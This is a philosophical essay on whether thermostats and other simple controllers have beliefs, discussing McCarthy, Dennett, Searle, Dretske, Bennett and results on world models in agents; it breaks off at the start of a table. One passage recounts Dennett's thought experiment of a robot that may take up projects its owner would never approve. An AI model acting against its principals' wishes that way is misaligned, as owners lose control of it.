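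The principle also depends on assumptions that an on/off thermostat doesn't meet. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examine a version in which the controller must stop responding to the room whenever the room is in an acceptable state. They object that this fails when the target includes a margin for error and the controller has to respond to disturbances to stay within it. A thermostat with a dead band is a similar case. If any temperature from 19°C to 21°C is acceptable, the thermostat keeps the room in that range only by responding when the temperature reaches either edge. Another assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in general, is that each state of the outside world eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. With a thermostat, the room may be at 19.5°C or 20.5°C, and the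 furnace on or off, in the same weather.

### Reading beliefs into a successful thermostat

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci instead ask when an observer can consistently interpret a controller as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The observer first chooses a good set, which contains all the combined states of the controller and its surroundings that count as success. The controller is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of states, called a regulating set, that the system never leaves once inside.

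Suppose again that the room warms or cools by one degree per step, but that the thermostat now sets its switch by the newest reading. We count 19°C to 21°C as success. If we start at 20°C with the heating off, the system cycles through four states: 19°C and on, 20°C and on, 21°C and off, 20°C and off. These states form a regulating set. We identify what the thermostat believes by the temperatures that occur with each switch position. When the heating is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when the heating is off, it believes the room is at 20°C or 21°C.

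These beliefs also have to change consistently. A person who thought the room was at 19°C or 20°C, and knew the heating was on, would expect 20°C or 21°C next. If the thermostat then reads 21°C, it turns the heating off and believes "20°C or 21°C", which includes the actual temperature. If it reads 20°C, a person would conclude that the room is at exactly 20°C, but the thermostat leaves the heating on and goes back to believing "19°C or 20°C". The theorem allows a belief to become vaguer than the evidence warrants, but not more precise. Virgo and colleagues prove that a controller is a good regulator exactly when we can ascribe beliefs to it that change in this way and always imply that its goal is met.

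These beliefs differ from the ones McCarthy ascribed to the thermostat. In this interpretation it never believes the room is too cold, because the regulating set includes only acceptable temperatures. If somebody moves the thermostat to a room at 10°C, it will turn the heating on, and according to our list it will then believe the room is at 19°C or 20°C. The theorem guarantees sensible beliefs only while regulation succeeds, whereas McCarthy wanted the thermostat's beliefs to explain what it does when the room is cold.

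The observer has to decide what counts as the controller, what its goal is, and which regulating set explains how it achieves that goal. Different choices lead the observer to ascribe different beliefs to it. The environment in the theorem doesn't have to be the real one. If a thermostat would work equally well in a bedroom and a greenhouse, we can interpret it as having a model of either.

The beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues' example is a doorstop, which has only one state. We can say that it believes the door is in one of the positions that count as success, but this belief never changes, so there is little reason to take it seriously. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The thermostat has two beliefs about the room, which makes them slightly less trivial than the doorstop's. With a powerful enough furnace, though, its belief about the weather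 never changes, because either position of the switch can occur at any outdoor temperature in the usual range.

The controller that adds up its errors does better here. In steady weather, once the room has settled, each stored total corresponds to a single outdoor temperature, so we can interpret the controller as certain that it is, say, 0°C outside. But Baltieri and colleagues show that, for the kind of model the internal model principle provides, what the controller observes makes no difference to what it believes next. As long as the room stays at 20°C, every reading is the same and gives the controller no new information.

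### Agents that must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must contain a model that matches their real environment, however an observer describes them. The model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof applies to agents that can follow complicated instructions, such as to reach several states in order or to complete either of two sequences. An instruction's depth is the number of goals in its longest sequence. For every instruction up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

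The proof shows how to recover these estimates by giving the agent instructions and watching what it does. Suppose that running a boiler for ten minutes warms a room from 18°C to 19°C with probability 0.7, but we don't know the figure. We tell the agent that it will have ten attempts, with the room returned to 18°C between them, and that to succeed it must either press a green button first and then warm the room at most k times, or press a red button first and then warm it more than k times. If k is 6, red gives it a 65% chance of success and green 35%. If k is 7, red gives it 38% and green 62%. A perfect agent therefore changes from red to green when k reaches 7, so we estimate the probability as (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65.

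If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

An instruction with ten attempts has depth 21, and the limit is about 0.14 for a perfect agent. With a hundred attempts, the limit is less than 0.05. We can therefore recover a more accurate model from an agent that can follow longer instructions or fails less often.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For instructions of depth 50, the average error in the recovered model fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some instructions. But the agents all planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would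 have one anyway.

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to succeed at far fewer instructions than the original theorem required. Agents that act at random must still learn about their environment, although the estimates recovered from them are less accurate.

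An agent that pursues only immediate goals can act optimally without a model of how likely each action is to succeed. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose two heaters are equally likely to warm the room in the next ten minutes. Choosing either is optimal whether they work 10% or 90% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from the choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract even a rough estimate of such probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

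A thermostat is exempt because the dial, which is the only way to give it instructions, can't express an instruction such as "warm the room to 22°C, let it cool to 18°C, then do whichever of two other tasks is easier." A person could turn the dial at the right moments, but then the person would be following the instruction. If we tested the thermostat at every temperature and setting, we would learn only that it turns the heating on one degree below the setting and off one degree above. We would get the same results in a caravan and a church hall, so they wouldn't show us how either one warms up. The controller that adds up its errors is also exempt. Its total matches the weather, but we can't use that total to predict what would happen if someone opened a window.

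Even for agents that qualify, Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in the model. They don't claim to show what the agent knows or that it uses the model to plan.

### Does tracking something amount to believing it?

The argument from good control to beliefs therefore fails for the thermostat. That doesn't refute McCarthy, who ascribed to it only beliefs about whether the room was too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat doesn't need a model of how rooms behave to have those beliefs. It may be enough that the strip's curl tracks the temperature.

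But many things track temperature without having beliefs about it. A household's gas meter runs faster in cold weather, so its readings contain information about the temperature outside. We could exclude the meter by requiring the state to also control behaviour in a way that suits what it tracks. The thermostat's strip meets this condition, and so does the stored total in the more sophisticated controller. A total of 2,000 watts, for example, is exactly right when it is 0°C outside.

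This still seems too little to count as a belief. Like the thermostat's switch, the total can lead to only one kind of action, and we can predict that action just as well from "it is set to 2,000 watts" as from "it believes that it is 0°C outside".

The total also may not track the outdoor temperature in particular. Suppose it is still 0°C outside, and five guests arrive who each give off 100 watts. The room now needs only 1,500 watts from the heater, and the total falls until the heater supplies that amount. In an empty room, the same total would mean that it was 5°C outside. The controller keeps the room at 20°C whether we say that the guests have given it a false belief about the weather or that it has a true belief about how much heat the room needs.

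## Settling what the belief is about and whether it can be false

It is also unclear what a simple thermostat's beliefs are about, and until we know that, we can't tell whether they are true. McCarthy settled the subject himself by putting "the room" into the sentences he used to state the beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett asks whether a thermostat is connected to the world richly enough to justify such words.

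### From "the room" to "the A"

"Going along with the gag", Dennett first allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. Some of the beliefs are about whether the room needs heating or cooling, some are about whether the boiler is running, and one is that running the boiler is the way to get a warmer room. He then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With letters in place of the concepts it lacks, the thermostat can believe only that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

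His reason is that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody attached it to a different sensor and output.

| | Room | Water tank | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The room | The tank | The train |
| F | Warm | Full | Fast |
| G | Cold | Empty | Slow |
| K | Turn on the boiler | Open the inlet | Open the throttle |

This is easiest to imagine with an electronic thermostat. Its sensor supplies a voltage, and the rest of the circuit would work the same way if the voltage came from a float or a speedometer. In a mechanical thermostat, the strip both senses the temperature and makes the comparison. To connect the device to a tank, we would have to remove the strip, leaving little except a contact and a dial.

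"The A is too F" is neither true nor false until we say what A and F are, so nobody could believe it as it stands. For Dennett, the thermostat's connections determine what A and F are. Its belief is about a particular boiler because somebody attached it to that boiler, and he asks what other boiler we would want to say it was about. The connection gives the state a meaning "of a sort" and conditions under which it is true. But an electrician could easily give the state a completely different meaning by connecting the thermostat to something else, without changing its circuit.

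### Eyes, ears and a fuel budget

Dennett then adds connections one at a time. The controller gets an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. It gets some facts about geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping around the doors.

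Each added fact makes some interpretations of A and F harder to maintain. People don't huddle together because a tank is running low, and a tank can be full in Winnipeg in any month. Sealing the gaps around a door doesn't make a train go faster. No single fact is decisive, since people also shiver when they are ill and fuel dealers also supply railways. But very few quantities fall when people shiver, are low in Winnipeg in December, and rise when somebody burns fuel and seals the gaps around a door.

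Dennett also puts this in terms of logic. A model of a set of sentences assigns things and properties to their terms so that all the sentences are true. As the controller's states become more connected, fewer models fit them, until in practice, though never in principle, only one remains. Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room, because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work. He thinks McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms makes the same point, since a longer text is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

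Adding sensors narrows the interpretation only if the controller can reach a state from several kinds of evidence and use it to draw further conclusions. Dennett therefore specifies that the eye must be a general visual system, not "a mere shivering-object detector". If the eye did nothing but close a contact when somebody shivered, we could replace it with a float as easily as we replaced the temperature sensor.

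The surroundings also constrain the controller's state. A simple thermostat rewired to a tank goes on switching as before, but if the enriched controller is moved to a pumping station, its eye and ear will register the change and it will go into a different state. According to Dennett, when people say that a system contains a representation of its environment, they mean this close fit between the system's organisation and the environment.

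### Which boiler are your beliefs about?

Dennett uses Twin Earth, a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, to answer the objection that the thermostat's states have no content of their own if we have to look at its wiring to find out what they are about. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, including a double of you, except for some property that you can't detect. For example, what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If somebody instantly exchanged you for your double, you would never notice.

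Suppose you have an exact double with a boiler in their own cellar. When you believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about your boiler and not your double's. Nothing inside you distinguishes the two, just as nothing inside a control circuit determines whether it is regulating temperature, speed or water. The difference must come from where you are and what you have dealt with. Human beliefs therefore also depend partly on surroundings for what they are about.

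This answers the objection, but it doesn't make the thermostat equal to us. A tank can serve as a thermostat's Twin Earth, whereas yours would have to be a near-replica of Earth, or you would notice the difference when you arrived. Dennett calls this a difference of degree, though a very large one.

### Is there a little belief at the bottom of the scale?

Dennett concludes from the series of enriched controllers that "there is no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat becomes a system that really represents the world. The simple thermostat has a minimally demanding representation, fancier thermostats and household robots have more demanding ones, and humans come at the end of the series.

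We can't conclude that a thermostat represents its room a little just because it's hard to point to a single addition that would turn a mechanism into something that represents its room. If we build a heap of sand one grain at a time, no particular grain turns it into a heap, yet a single grain isn't a slight heap. But if we warm a bath one degree at a time, the water has some heat from the beginning. Both processes are gradual, so we can't tell from gradualness alone whether representing is more like being a heap or having heat.

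Dennett's example of the lectern shows that a gradual series can start with something that has no beliefs. We could make a thermostat from a plain brass bar by bonding steel to it, coiling it, mounting a dial and bringing a contact gradually closer. This series has no magic moment either, but the bar is no more a believer than the lectern, since ascribing beliefs to it would help us predict nothing. If Dennett can accept that this series begins with no belief at all, he can't use gradualness to rule out that the series from the thermostat to the robot does too. Bennett, who also thinks that having beliefs is a matter of degree, points out that things can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

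Still, a thermostat fits its surroundings to a small degree, and the enriched controller fits its own much more closely. The thermostat would work only with a quantity that rises when it does K and falls when it stops, so it could regulate a tank but not the time of day. If representing something just is fitting one's surroundings in this way while controlling behaviour, then the thermostat represents something. Dennett thinks that only a state's role in regulating behaviour could make it a representation. But this is a premise about what representation is, and someone who rejects it can accept every step from the thermostat to the robot and still deny that the thermostat represents anything.

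The machine's internal design may not change so gradually, either. Dennett notes that when engineers add ten percent more inputs to a system, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. Brains have somehow avoided this growth, and he infers that they must use some compact and extendable method of representation. Human language is the only model we have of such a method. This suggests that the brain works in a language of thought, an idea he considers well worth pursuing but far from certain. If he is right about the growth in complexity, then somewhere between the thermostat and the robot the engineers have to change their method and not just add parts, though the behaviour might still improve gradually. Dennett warns that understanding the inside of a simple system tells us very little about the inside of a complex one.

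### A candle under the thermostat

If the thermostat has a belief about the room, it must be possible for that belief to be false. McCarthy's example of the child who fools a thermostat with a candle seems to be a case of false belief. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C, the room is at 17°C, and the candle has heated the strip to 23°C. The circuit opens and the furnace stops, although the room is cold. The child has fooled the thermostat only if the thermostat is mistaken, which depends on what we take its state to be about.

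| Possible content | True or false? |
|---|---|
| The room is too hot | False |
| The air just below the thermostat is too hot | True |
| The strip is too hot | True |
| Either the room is too hot or there is a candle nearby | True |

All four fit what the thermostat does, because it would open the circuit in the same circumstances whichever we chose. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the contents it produces have the form "either ... or". *Covariance II*, a chapter on his work, explains how the problem arises from what he called the crude causal theory, in which a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. But things that aren't cats sometimes cause people to think "cat", and not every cat does. Likewise, candles reliably open the circuit, so by the crude theory the thermostat's state must be about candles as well as warm rooms. If we keep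 adding causes to the content, the thermostat can never be wrong.

Bennett points out that if something can be neither mistaken nor ignorant, saying that it believes a proposition adds nothing to saying that the proposition is true. So to defend McCarthy's description of the candle, we need a reason to prefer the first row of the table to the other three.

### The purposes of makers and owners

The obvious reason to say the belief is about the room is that the manufacturer put the strip there to respond to the room, not to candles. If that settles the matter, the thermostat has gone wrong because the strip is supposed to be warm when the room is warm, and today a candle is warming it instead.

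Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tests this idea on the coin detector in an American drinks machine. A US quarter puts the detector into a state that we may take to mean "US quarter here now", though the detector occasionally accepts a worthless slug by mistake. Then the machine is moved to Panama. According to a coin dealer Dennett consulted, US mints struck the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins differ only in their design and writing, which the detector doesn't respond to. In Panama a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug, so the same internal state now means something else.

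According to Dennett, the machine identifies even the first quarter-balboa correctly if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect them. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its acceptance of that coin means nothing until somebody decides to use the machine.

We can do the same with the thermostat. Imagine that the warden of a wooden chapel mounts an old one above the candle rack and connects it to a lamp that lights whenever the circuit opens. The thermostat is now there to detect burning candles, and a hot afternoon causes a false alarm. We have to rewrite the table, even though the strip bends just as it did before.

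Purposes can therefore explain how a thermostat makes a mistake, but they don't always settle what its belief is about. A householder may hang the thermostat in the hall but care about the temperature in the bedroom. Dennett adds that makers and owners can be fools. Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch and a superb paperweight, and he thinks we often learn more about what a thing is for by looking at what it does well than by asking its maker. When two accounts of a thing's function are equally good, he says there is no further fact about which is right.

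The answer also relies on people who already have purposes and beliefs, so it can't explain where their beliefs get their content unless somebody designed those people too.

### Dretske on jobs and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for a kind of content that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) summarises the theory he presented in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). In this theory, one state indicates another if it would occur only when the other does, as smoke indicates fire. An indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the job of indicating something. A belief is a representation whose content helps to determine what its owner does. Dretske describes beliefs, using an older phrase, as maps by which we steer.

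A state can't indicate something falsely. In an example that Dennett quotes, a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit doesn't indicate that anyone is at the door, whatever its designer intended. Likewise, a strip that bends because of a candle doesn't indicate that the room is warm. But its function is still to indicate the room's temperature, and it is performing that function badly. So Dretske allows that the thermostat can represent the room, and can do so wrongly. Stich confirms that Dretske counts the strip as a representation of the temperature, with a function that the designer decides.

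On this theory, the thermostat lacks a content that explains its behaviour without help from the designer. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces the underlying problem with the example of raising his arm to switch on a computer. If nerves can completely explain the arm's movement, it is unclear what is left for his reasons to explain. Dretske's solution is to distinguish two kinds of cause, which *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) illustrates with a computer. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, because they make moving the mouse have that effect.

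When a thermostat starts the furnace, the triggering cause is the cooling of the strip. The structuring cause is whatever led to a circuit in which a bent strip starts the furnace. Here, a manufacturer built the circuit that way, knowing that the strip's shape indicates the temperature. This connection between shape and temperature helps explain the thermostat's behavior, but only through the manufacturer's knowledge of it. The wiring depends on what the manufacturer believes about the strip, whether or not it is true, so a manufacturer who falsely believed that some other strip bent in the cold would have wired that strip the same way.

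Stich illustrates the contrast with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar delivers food when a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but at first this state doesn't make it press the bar. Through conditioning, the state begins to cause pressing, because pressing delivers food when the light is on. Nobody has to know which state in the rat's brain indicates the light, or connect it to anything. In Dretske's view, the state then has the function of indicating the light and has become a belief, or at least something close to one.

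Dretske wasn't always so willing to credit animals with beliefs. In a passage that Beckermann quotes, he groups dogs with machines because, in his view, what a sign means plays no part in explaining how either reacts to it. A state of a dog's nervous system may mean that marijuana is nearby and make the dog's tail move, but Dretske denies that the tail moves because of what the state means. Yet a dog that signals marijuana has presumably learned to do so, just as the rat learned to press the bar. If the conditioned rat has a belief, it is hard to see why the trained dog doesn't have one too.

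### Does learning settle the content?

Even if learning gives a state some content, it may not settle what that content is. In Stich's more detailed description of the rat's box, the experimenter closes one switch that turns on the light and another that connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and also that it will produce food. The state indicates that the city's power grid is working too, though Stich can see that this isn't the state's function. But he has no idea how to choose between the light, the chow and the food as the state's content.

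A more natural example has the same result. Fido's owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears someone fumbling with the lock. The state that sends him there indicates a certain sound, a drunken Clyde, an angry Clyde and an approaching beating. These always occurred together while Fido was learning, so his learning history doesn't settle which of them the state is about.

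Dennett reports a different objection from Fodor. Dretske's account requires a learning period in which the state acquires its content, followed by a period in which the content is fixed and the animal can get things wrong. Fodor asked what marks the end of the learning period. If nothing does, the first mistake after training could equally count as part of the training.

Dretske also has to deny that anyone is born with beliefs, and he accepts this in letters to Dennett. Dennett responds with the newly hatched cuckoo, which looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. The chick didn't learn to do this and has no idea why it does it, but there is a reason. If a state can acquire a function from what happened during one animal's life, Dennett sees no reason why an inherited state can't acquire one from what happened to the animal's ancestors.

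### Dennett on borrowed functions

Dennett's larger reply is that people are in the same position as the coin detector. He asks us to imagine someone who plans to hibernate until 2401 to see the 25th century. A fixed shelter might end up in the way of a new road, so this person builds a giant robot to carry the hibernation capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and bargain with other robots on similar missions. Over four centuries it may take up projects its owner would never have approved of. Anyone who thinks artifacts get all their content from us must say that the robot only seems to decide and plan, however well it performs.

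Dennett then points out that biologists describe us in much the same way. Richard Dawkins, for example, describes our bodies as survival machines that evolved because they preserved genes. If the robot's states have only borrowed content because the robot exists to serve its owner, then our states must have only borrowed content too. Dennett accepts this conclusion and holds that our states get their functions from natural selection, much as the coin detector gets its function from the people who choose it.

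This gives him a way to deal with the candle. Many animals, from fish to humans, have special machinery for detecting patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. The most cautious description of its signal is "vertical symmetry on the retina", which would almost never be false. But the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked what use such a detector could be, and noticed that before there were church fronts, almost the only things in nature with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. So the signal means roughly "someone is looking at you", and a church front produces a false alarm. "The strip is too hot" is the equivalent of the cautious description, because it is true but nobody installs a strip to find out how hot the strip is.

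The two ways of borrowing differ, however. The thermostat's content comes from the manufacturer's thought that the strip should follow the room's temperature. Dennett himself says that natural selection has no thoughts, and describes it as a blind process that responds to reasons without representing them. If content can arise from a process that has none, then the content of our beliefs, unlike the thermostat's content, doesn't come from anyone else's thoughts. Somebody could accept everything Dennett says about evolution and still hold that ours is the first content in the series. Searle, who distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from the derived and as-if kinds, would insist on this difference.

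Dennett would rather deny that our own beliefs have perfectly definite contents. He adapts an example from Putnam, in which a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas the tribe has ever encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of that general chemical family. Dennett thinks the tribe's past and present dispositions may not settle which it means, and if they don't, there is no answer to discover.

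### Bennett's objection to histories

Bennett agrees with Dennett that what an animal believes depends on its relations with its surroundings, but not that it depends on evolution. People successfully ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection. Bennett thinks an animal's beliefs depend on how it behaves and how it would behave in other situations.

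Bennett considers an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes, when the wind blows one past, a piece of bark of the same size and shape. We might say that the animal always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong. We might instead say that it thinks "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark, that it always thinks it is getting one or the other, or that it thinks only that it is getting something small and dark. To choose between these descriptions, Bennett looks at what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies but ignores every other opportunity to eat bark, it wants flies and not bark. That is evidence that it snapped at the bark because it mistook it for a fly.

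The same method gives no such result for the thermostat. It responds to warm rooms only in ways that it also responds to candles, because everything it does depends on the same strip. Bennett similarly says that, without the owners' wishes, we have no solid basis for calling any of the coin detector's states errors, but he sees no need for one. The machine is too simple to meet his unity condition, so we can say "There is no 'error' here" without implying that animals never make mistakes. A thermostat may malfunction, and the child may have interfered with it, but on this view it isn't mistaken about the room.

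The result changes when we hold the candle under Dennett's enriched controller. The strip is at 23°C, but the eye detects people shivering, and somebody complains aloud of the cold. If the controller keeps the furnace on and looks for a fault in the strip, its behaviour follows the state of the room even when the strip's temperature doesn't. This gives us a reason to say its beliefs are about the room, without asking the manufacturer. If the child also draws the curtains and gives everyone false moustaches and fans, so that the controller shuts off the heat, we can say it wrongly believes the room is too hot.

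Adding a few more sensors wouldn't settle whether the belief is about the room. Suppose a controller has three strips on different walls and follows the middle reading. With a candle under one strip, the readings are 23°C, 17°C and 17°C, so the controller follows 17°C and leaves the furnace on. Its behaviour no longer depends on any single strip, but we can still describe it as responding to the middle reading rather than to the room. With candles under two strips, it would be responding correctly to a middle reading of 23°C, even though the room was still at 17°C. To rule out that description, the controller would need several ways of sensing the room that aren't all combined into a single number.

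For Bennett, a history does give us reason to expect a pattern of behavior to continue, but it doesn't determine what the animal or machine believes. Suppose we have watched an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing, and now the only food is underground. We need some reason to think that the earlier successes weren't a coincidence and that the animal will dig. Evolution can provide one, because the animal's ancestors survived by having many ways of getting food. So can learning, if the animal can discover which movements work. Bennett mentions that deliberate creation could too, and this would cover a machine whose engineers gave it many ways of warming a room.

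### A thermostat that learned its settings

These disagreements have practical consequences when nobody wires in a controller's switching temperatures. A controller might have a single sensor and switching temperatures that start at random. For a month, a reference thermometer on the far wall sends a reward signal whenever the room is between 19°C and 21°C, and the controller keeps the settings that produce the most reward. It learns to turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The manufacturer then removes the reference thermometer, copies the settings into 10,000 new controllers and sells them. The table shows what follows if a child holds a candle under each kind of device.

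| What settles the content | Ordinary thermostat | Controller that learned | Factory copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers' and owners' purposes | It is wrong about the room | It is wrong about the room | It is wrong about the room |
| Dretske's learning | A false representation, but no belief | Possibly a false belief | A false representation, but no belief |
| Dennett's best account of its function | A very slight false belief | A very slight false belief | A very slight false belief |
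| Bennett's wider behaviour | No error | No error | No error |

Only Dretske's answer treats the controller that learned differently from its copies. In a letter about the survival robot, he told Dennett that an artifact might acquire content of its own, but couldn't have it at the moment of creation. The copies have exactly the same settings and behavior as the original, but on this view they have only the functions that the manufacturer assigned them. Even the original's functions may still depend on the manufacturer's purposes, because somebody chose the signal that serves as its reward, whereas a rat needs food whatever the experimenter wants.

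Learning can nevertheless change what counts as a mistake. Suppose the sensor reads two degrees high throughout the month. An ordinary thermostat would always misrepresent the temperature, and would let the room fall to 17°C before turning on the heating. The learning controller would settle on readings of 21°C and 23°C as its switching points, which keep the room between 19°C and 21°C. On Dretske's account, a reading of 23°C has acquired the function of indicating that the room is at 21°C, and it does this correctly. If a repairer then fits an accurate sensor in both devices, the ordinary thermostat will represent the temperature correctly, but the learning controller will start to misrepresent it and keep the room between 21°C and 23°C.

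Stich's objection applies to the candle, though. If nobody brought a candle near the sensor during that month, the sensor and the room were warm at the same times, and the controller's training gives us no reason to prefer "the room is too hot" to "the sensor is too hot". Dennett could say the same of the tribe and its marsh gas. Training the controller with candles near the sensor would help only if it had some other way to distinguish a warm room from a warm sensor, such as a second sensor across the room. It might then learn to disregard the sensor above the flame.

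For Bennett, it matters more whether the controller can still learn. If the manufacturer leaves the learning switched on and adds some sensors and motors, the controller may learn that an open front door means the room will soon be cold, or that closing the blinds at dusk keeps the heat in. We would then have some reason to expect it to find other ways of keeping the room warm, including ways we haven't seen. If the manufacturer instead fixes the settings on the day of sale, we can expect only the responses the controller has already learned.

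## Testing Searle's case that the thermostat believes nothing

McCarthy and Dennett both credit the thermostat with at least a slight belief. Searle credits it with none. Most of his case takes up three paragraphs of *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, where he is defending the Chinese room, his thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols they don't understand. The case combines five claims:

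- Thermostats have no beliefs. The study of the mind starts from facts like this, so a theory that denies it is false.
- If thermostats had beliefs, mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind would have lost its subject.
- Real beliefs have features that nothing in a thermostat has.
- People say that thermostats perceive things because our tools are extensions of our purposes.
- The difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves and not in the eye of the beholder.

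Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. None of them depends on a prejudice against machines. Searle says that we are machines and can think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too.

### A fact to start from

Searle acknowledges that he is asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs. Starting from clear cases is a reasonable way to study belief, and McCarthy recommended it too. Most people would reject a theory that implied no human being had ever believed anything. Everyone in this dispute agrees that people have beliefs, but McCarthy and Dennett hold that thermostats have them too, so Searle can't use the thermostat against them as a clear case.

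Marshall, a commentator on Searle's paper, suggested that science might overturn the supposed fact that thermostats have no beliefs, as it overturned the idea that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about the structure of tables, while we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that a thermostat had beliefs in the sense that he does, he said, we would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle it had a nervous system. He is surely right that nobody will find anything surprising inside one. But the dispute is also about what believing is, and we don't know all the relevant facts about that. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar complaint about Searle's use of "obvious" and "absurd" when they were arguing about consciousness. He wrote that "one person's obvious truth is another person's absurdity" in *Response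 to Searle* (1997), a letter to the New York Review of Books.

In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), the second of his Reith Lectures, Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that it was too hot in here, too cold in here, and just right. Searle admired McCarthy's courage, but told listeners that claims of this kind could be "simply and decisively refuted".

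Searle's refutation was about computer programs, which are sets of rules for handling symbols by their shape. He argued that shape alone gives a symbol no meaning, and thoughts have meaning, so running a program can't by itself produce thoughts. But McCarthy didn't say that the thermostat has beliefs because it runs a program. An ordinary mechanical thermostat runs no program, except in the trivial sense in which Searle says a pen runs the program "Stay there". The case for its beliefs depends on how its metal strip responds to the room and controls the furnace. To answer that case, Searle would have to use his claim about robots, that connecting a computer to cameras and motors gives its symbols no meaning unless some mind represents the connections. Anyone who thinks the right connections are enough for a minimal belief will reject that claim.

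### Would mind be everywhere?

Searle's warning that mind would be everywhere starts from McCarthy's remark that having beliefs seems to be characteristic of "most machines capable of problem solving performance". Searle takes this to cover most of the other machines in the room, including the telephone, the tape recorder, the adding machine and the light switch. But McCarthy was writing about machines that can solve problems, which a light switch can't do. In his comment of April 1980, McCarthy denies holding a "pantheistic notion" that all machinery believes, and names telephones, light switches and calculators as machines he doesn't mean.

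He also offers a test. We can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only if somebody's knowledge of it "can best be expressed" that way and the beliefs satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. He says thermostats are sometimes such systems.

The 1980 test is stricter than McCarthy's original criteria. Those criteria compare one set of beliefs only with another, so they count Shoham's light switch as having beliefs. The 1980 test also compares beliefs with any other way of expressing what someone knows about the machine. Nearly everyone's knowledge of a light switch is best expressed by saying which position is on, so the switch fails. The thermostat can still pass the test when the person describing it is a child who knows only that a candle will fool it.

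The thermostat's ability to be wrong is not enough for it to pass, because we can fool a light switch too. If someone backs into the switch in the dark, the light comes on although nobody wanted it, and on Shoham's description the switch has a false belief about our wishes. The two machines differ more clearly in feedback, since the thermostat changes the temperature it measures and so keeps correcting the room, while nothing that happens to the light affects the switch. However, McCarthy does not include feedback in any of his criteria. He can exclude the switch only with the comparison he added in 1980, and that comparison also excludes the thermostat for anyone who knows the plain rule.

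*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which places McCarthy among the interpretationists, points out that beliefs may be useful in explaining some behaviour even if another explanation is available. Under this more generous test, the plain rule that explains the thermostat's behaviour needn't disqualify it from having beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to the light switch.

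McCarthy's comparison with 0 and 1 gives a different reason for including thermostats, which is that a general theory should cover its simplest cases. Arithmetic would be more awkward without 0, because subtracting a number from itself would have no answer. It is harder to see what would go wrong in a theory of belief that left thermostats out, since it would cover dogs, people and time-sharing computers just as well without them.

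Even if thermostats had beliefs, the study of the mind would still have a subject. Searle says we wanted to know what distinguishes the mind from thermostats and livers. But physicists can explain why a furnace is hotter than a cellar even though everything has a temperature. Likewise, someone who thinks a thermostat has three beliefs can still ask how people come to have so many more, and how some of those can be about the battle of Waterloo. Searle's objection would be fair against a theory that livers and people have beliefs to the same degree, but neither McCarthy nor Dennett holds such a theory.

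### The features of a real belief

Searle asks his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take to establish that the "hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs, and he lists the features such beliefs would need. Here is how a thermostat compares with a dog and a baby a few months old on those features. The entries for the dog and baby are rough judgements.

| Feature | Thermostat | Dog | Young baby |
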